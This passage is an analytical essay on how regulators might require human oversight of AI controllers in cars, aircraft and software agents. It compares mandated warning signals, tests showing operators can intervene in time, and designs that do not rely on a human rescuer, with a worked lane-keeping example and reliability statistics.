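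The 2026 amendments also narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI used solely for purposes such as convenience or automation. A carmaker probably couldn't use this to reclassify lane keeping as a comfort feature because, according to Orrick, AI still qualifies if its failure would endanger people.

Article 14 would fit private motorists badly even if vehicle rules copied it word for word. It concerns what a maker provides to a "deployer", and the Act's definition of that term excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities. The definition would cover a taxi company but not someone driving to the shops.

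The Act probably applies more directly to surgical robots, since medical devices are in Section A, though the Commission can limit duties that overlap with existing device law. Most software agents fall outside the high-risk rules unless someone intends them for a listed use, such as screening job applicants. An agent that tidies a company's files may not have to provide any particular feedback.

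### Requiring particular signals

One option is a law that lists the signals a controller must give. It could require the steering wheel to move with the front wheels, a chime to sound when the car loses camera vision, and software outside an agent to record every action the agent takes.

The best argument for requiring a fixed list of signals is that such a rule is hard to evade. An inspector can check for a chime in a minute, without having to trust the maker's studies. Standard signals also help people who switch between machines, since a driver who rents a car shouldn't have to learn a new meaning for a red light. The list could include evidence that doesn't depend on the AI's own conclusions, such as the raw camera image, which makers have little commercial reason to provide.

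In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, insists that "human operators must remain the sole decision-making authority" and rejects "black box" systems whose inputs and decisions nobody can understand or track. It wants regulators to certify AI to the same standards as everything else on the aircraft, but it doesn't ask for specific signals.

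The main objection to requiring a list of signals is that a controller can provide all of them and still leave the operator uninformed. The relief valve's status light at Three Mile Island would have satisfied a rule requiring one. Lists also go out of date and tend to gain another alarm after each accident. If regulators specify signals, they should also specify what triggers them, such as the valve's measured position instead of the command to close it.

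### Requiring proof that people can intervene

Regulators could let designers choose the signals but require evidence that operators can correct the system's faults in time. The maker would introduce these faults in a simulator or on a test track, and enough ordinary operators would have to succeed. Wolfert's sidestick experiment is a rough model, because it counted the hard landings that pilots prevented.

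Such a rule would measure the outcome that matters and allow any technology that achieves it. It would also expose feedback that looks adequate in documentation but fails in use. Research on how to do this has begun, for example in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). EASA's question about whether the human role is realistic suggests a similar approach, though EASA combines it with objectives for the explanations themselves.

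The tests would need more people than most experiments in this field. To show with 95 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of operators can correct a fault, a company needs 59 successes in a row, because 0.95 to the power of 59 is just under 0.05. If one person fails, the company needs 93 people in total. Wolfert's result with linked sticks, 16 of 20 hard landings prevented, is compatible with a true rate from about 56 to 94 per cent. A participant can be fully surprised only once, so a company can't reach these numbers by testing the same people repeatedly.

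That is expensive but possible. A more serious objection is that the test covers only the faults its designers chose. Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS, for example, left out the other alarms. Participants also know they are being tested, while a real driver may have stopped paying attention after six uneventful months. A software update can change both the faults and the display, as FSD's new generated picture shows. Regulators would have to choose some of the faults themselves, keep them secret, include experienced users and repeat the test after major updates.

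### Requiring a controller that needs no rescuer

A third position is that the law should stop counting on people to make up for automation's failures. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a critic, Walter, who complains that "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea". Walter argues that adding a person creates new problems, including poor judgement about the AI's decisions. This weakens the case for relying on a person, though it doesn't show that the person should be removed.

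The strongest argument for requiring more than feedback is Bainbridge's irony that a more reliable machine leaves its operator with less practice, so better feedback may only postpone the problem. A duty to supervise can also get operators blamed for faults they had no time to correct. If the maker couldn't count on the operator to step in, it would have to limit what the controller can do, add independent checks or make the controller more reliable.

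The better drivers are at catching a system's errors, the more reliable the system has to become to be equally safe without them. Suppose a driving system makes a dangerous error once every 10,000 hours and drivers catch 99 per cent of them. That leaves one uncorrected error per million hours. Without the driver, the system has to be 100 times as reliable to match that rate.

Proving this is the main difficulty. If a system runs for T hours without a dangerous error, we can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 3/T. Showing that the rate is below one per million hours therefore takes about 3 million error-free hours. A fleet of 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover that in a month. But drivers would still have to supervise the system during that time, and a major update could mean starting again.

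Testing is much harder for airliners, because the usual target for a failure that would destroy the aircraft is one in a billion flight hours. The same calculation then gives 3 billion hours. A thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to reach that total. For conventional systems, engineers instead calculate the failure rate from known component failures and backups. They can't yet do this for a large network, because nobody can list all the ways it might fail. Crews also rescue aircraft, as they did in the 17 other airspeed failures that BEA studied. Removing the crew makes sense only once the manufacturer has evidence that the aircraft is safer without them.

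### One lane-keeping controller under three rules

An example shows how much the choice of rule matters. A learned controller is keeping a car in its lane at 100 km/h. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car is 1.9 metres wide, which leaves 0.8 metres on each side. A barrier stands 0.7 metres beyond the lane line. The controller misidentifies an old road marking as the edge of the lane and steers one degree off course.

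The car now drifts sideways at about half a metre per second and will hit the barrier in 3.1 seconds. For a rescue to work,

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time to harm

The table applies this to four designs. The drivers' times are invented for illustration, and "act" includes putting a hand on the wheel if necessary. In the last design, the software sounds a chime when its lane estimates begin to diverge, 1.5 seconds before the car starts to drift.

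| Feedback | Notice | Understand | Act | Total | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving wheel, hands on | 0.8 s | 1.0 s | 0.7 s | 2.5 s | 3.1 s |
| Moving wheel, hands off | 1.8 s | 1.0 s | 1.2 s | 4.0 s | 3.1 s |
| Planned path on a screen, hands off | 2.0 s | 0.5 s | 1.2 s | 3.7 s | 3.1 s |
| Planned path and early chime, hands off | 0.5 s | 1.2 s | 1.2 s | 2.9 s | 4.6 s |

Both designs with a moving wheel would meet a rule requiring the same physical signal, although the driver whose hands are off the wheel hits the barrier. Even with hands on the wheel, the signal is faint, because a one-degree change of course at this speed takes only a few degrees of steering. The screen without the chime would meet a rule requiring the same information, since it shows where the car is heading, but the driver looks at it too late. Only a rule requiring that the driver be able to intervene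 would distinguish the two designs that work from the others.

That rule still needs a pass mark, because many drivers could crash even if the average time is within the limit. Drivers with their hands on the wheel take 2.5 seconds on average, and the limit is 3.1. If drivers' total times follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.8 seconds, nearly one in four of these drivers would crash. About 77 per cent would react in time, compared with 98 per cent of those with the early chime.

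All four designs fail under a different fault, in which the controller follows an old marking straight on where the road bends with a radius of 800 metres. The wheel gives no warning movement, and the chime stays silent because the software's estimates all agree on the wrong line. The car reaches the barrier in about 1.8 seconds, too soon even for the driver who needs only 2.5 seconds.

At 50 km/h the same driver would have 3.5 seconds, so the carmaker could slow the car on bends where the markings are confusing. It could also check the lane against a map, or show that the error is rare enough to accept even if the driver doesn't correct it. Requiring more feedback after the error begins would not help, and a regulator shouldn't let the carmaker count the driver as a safeguard against this error.
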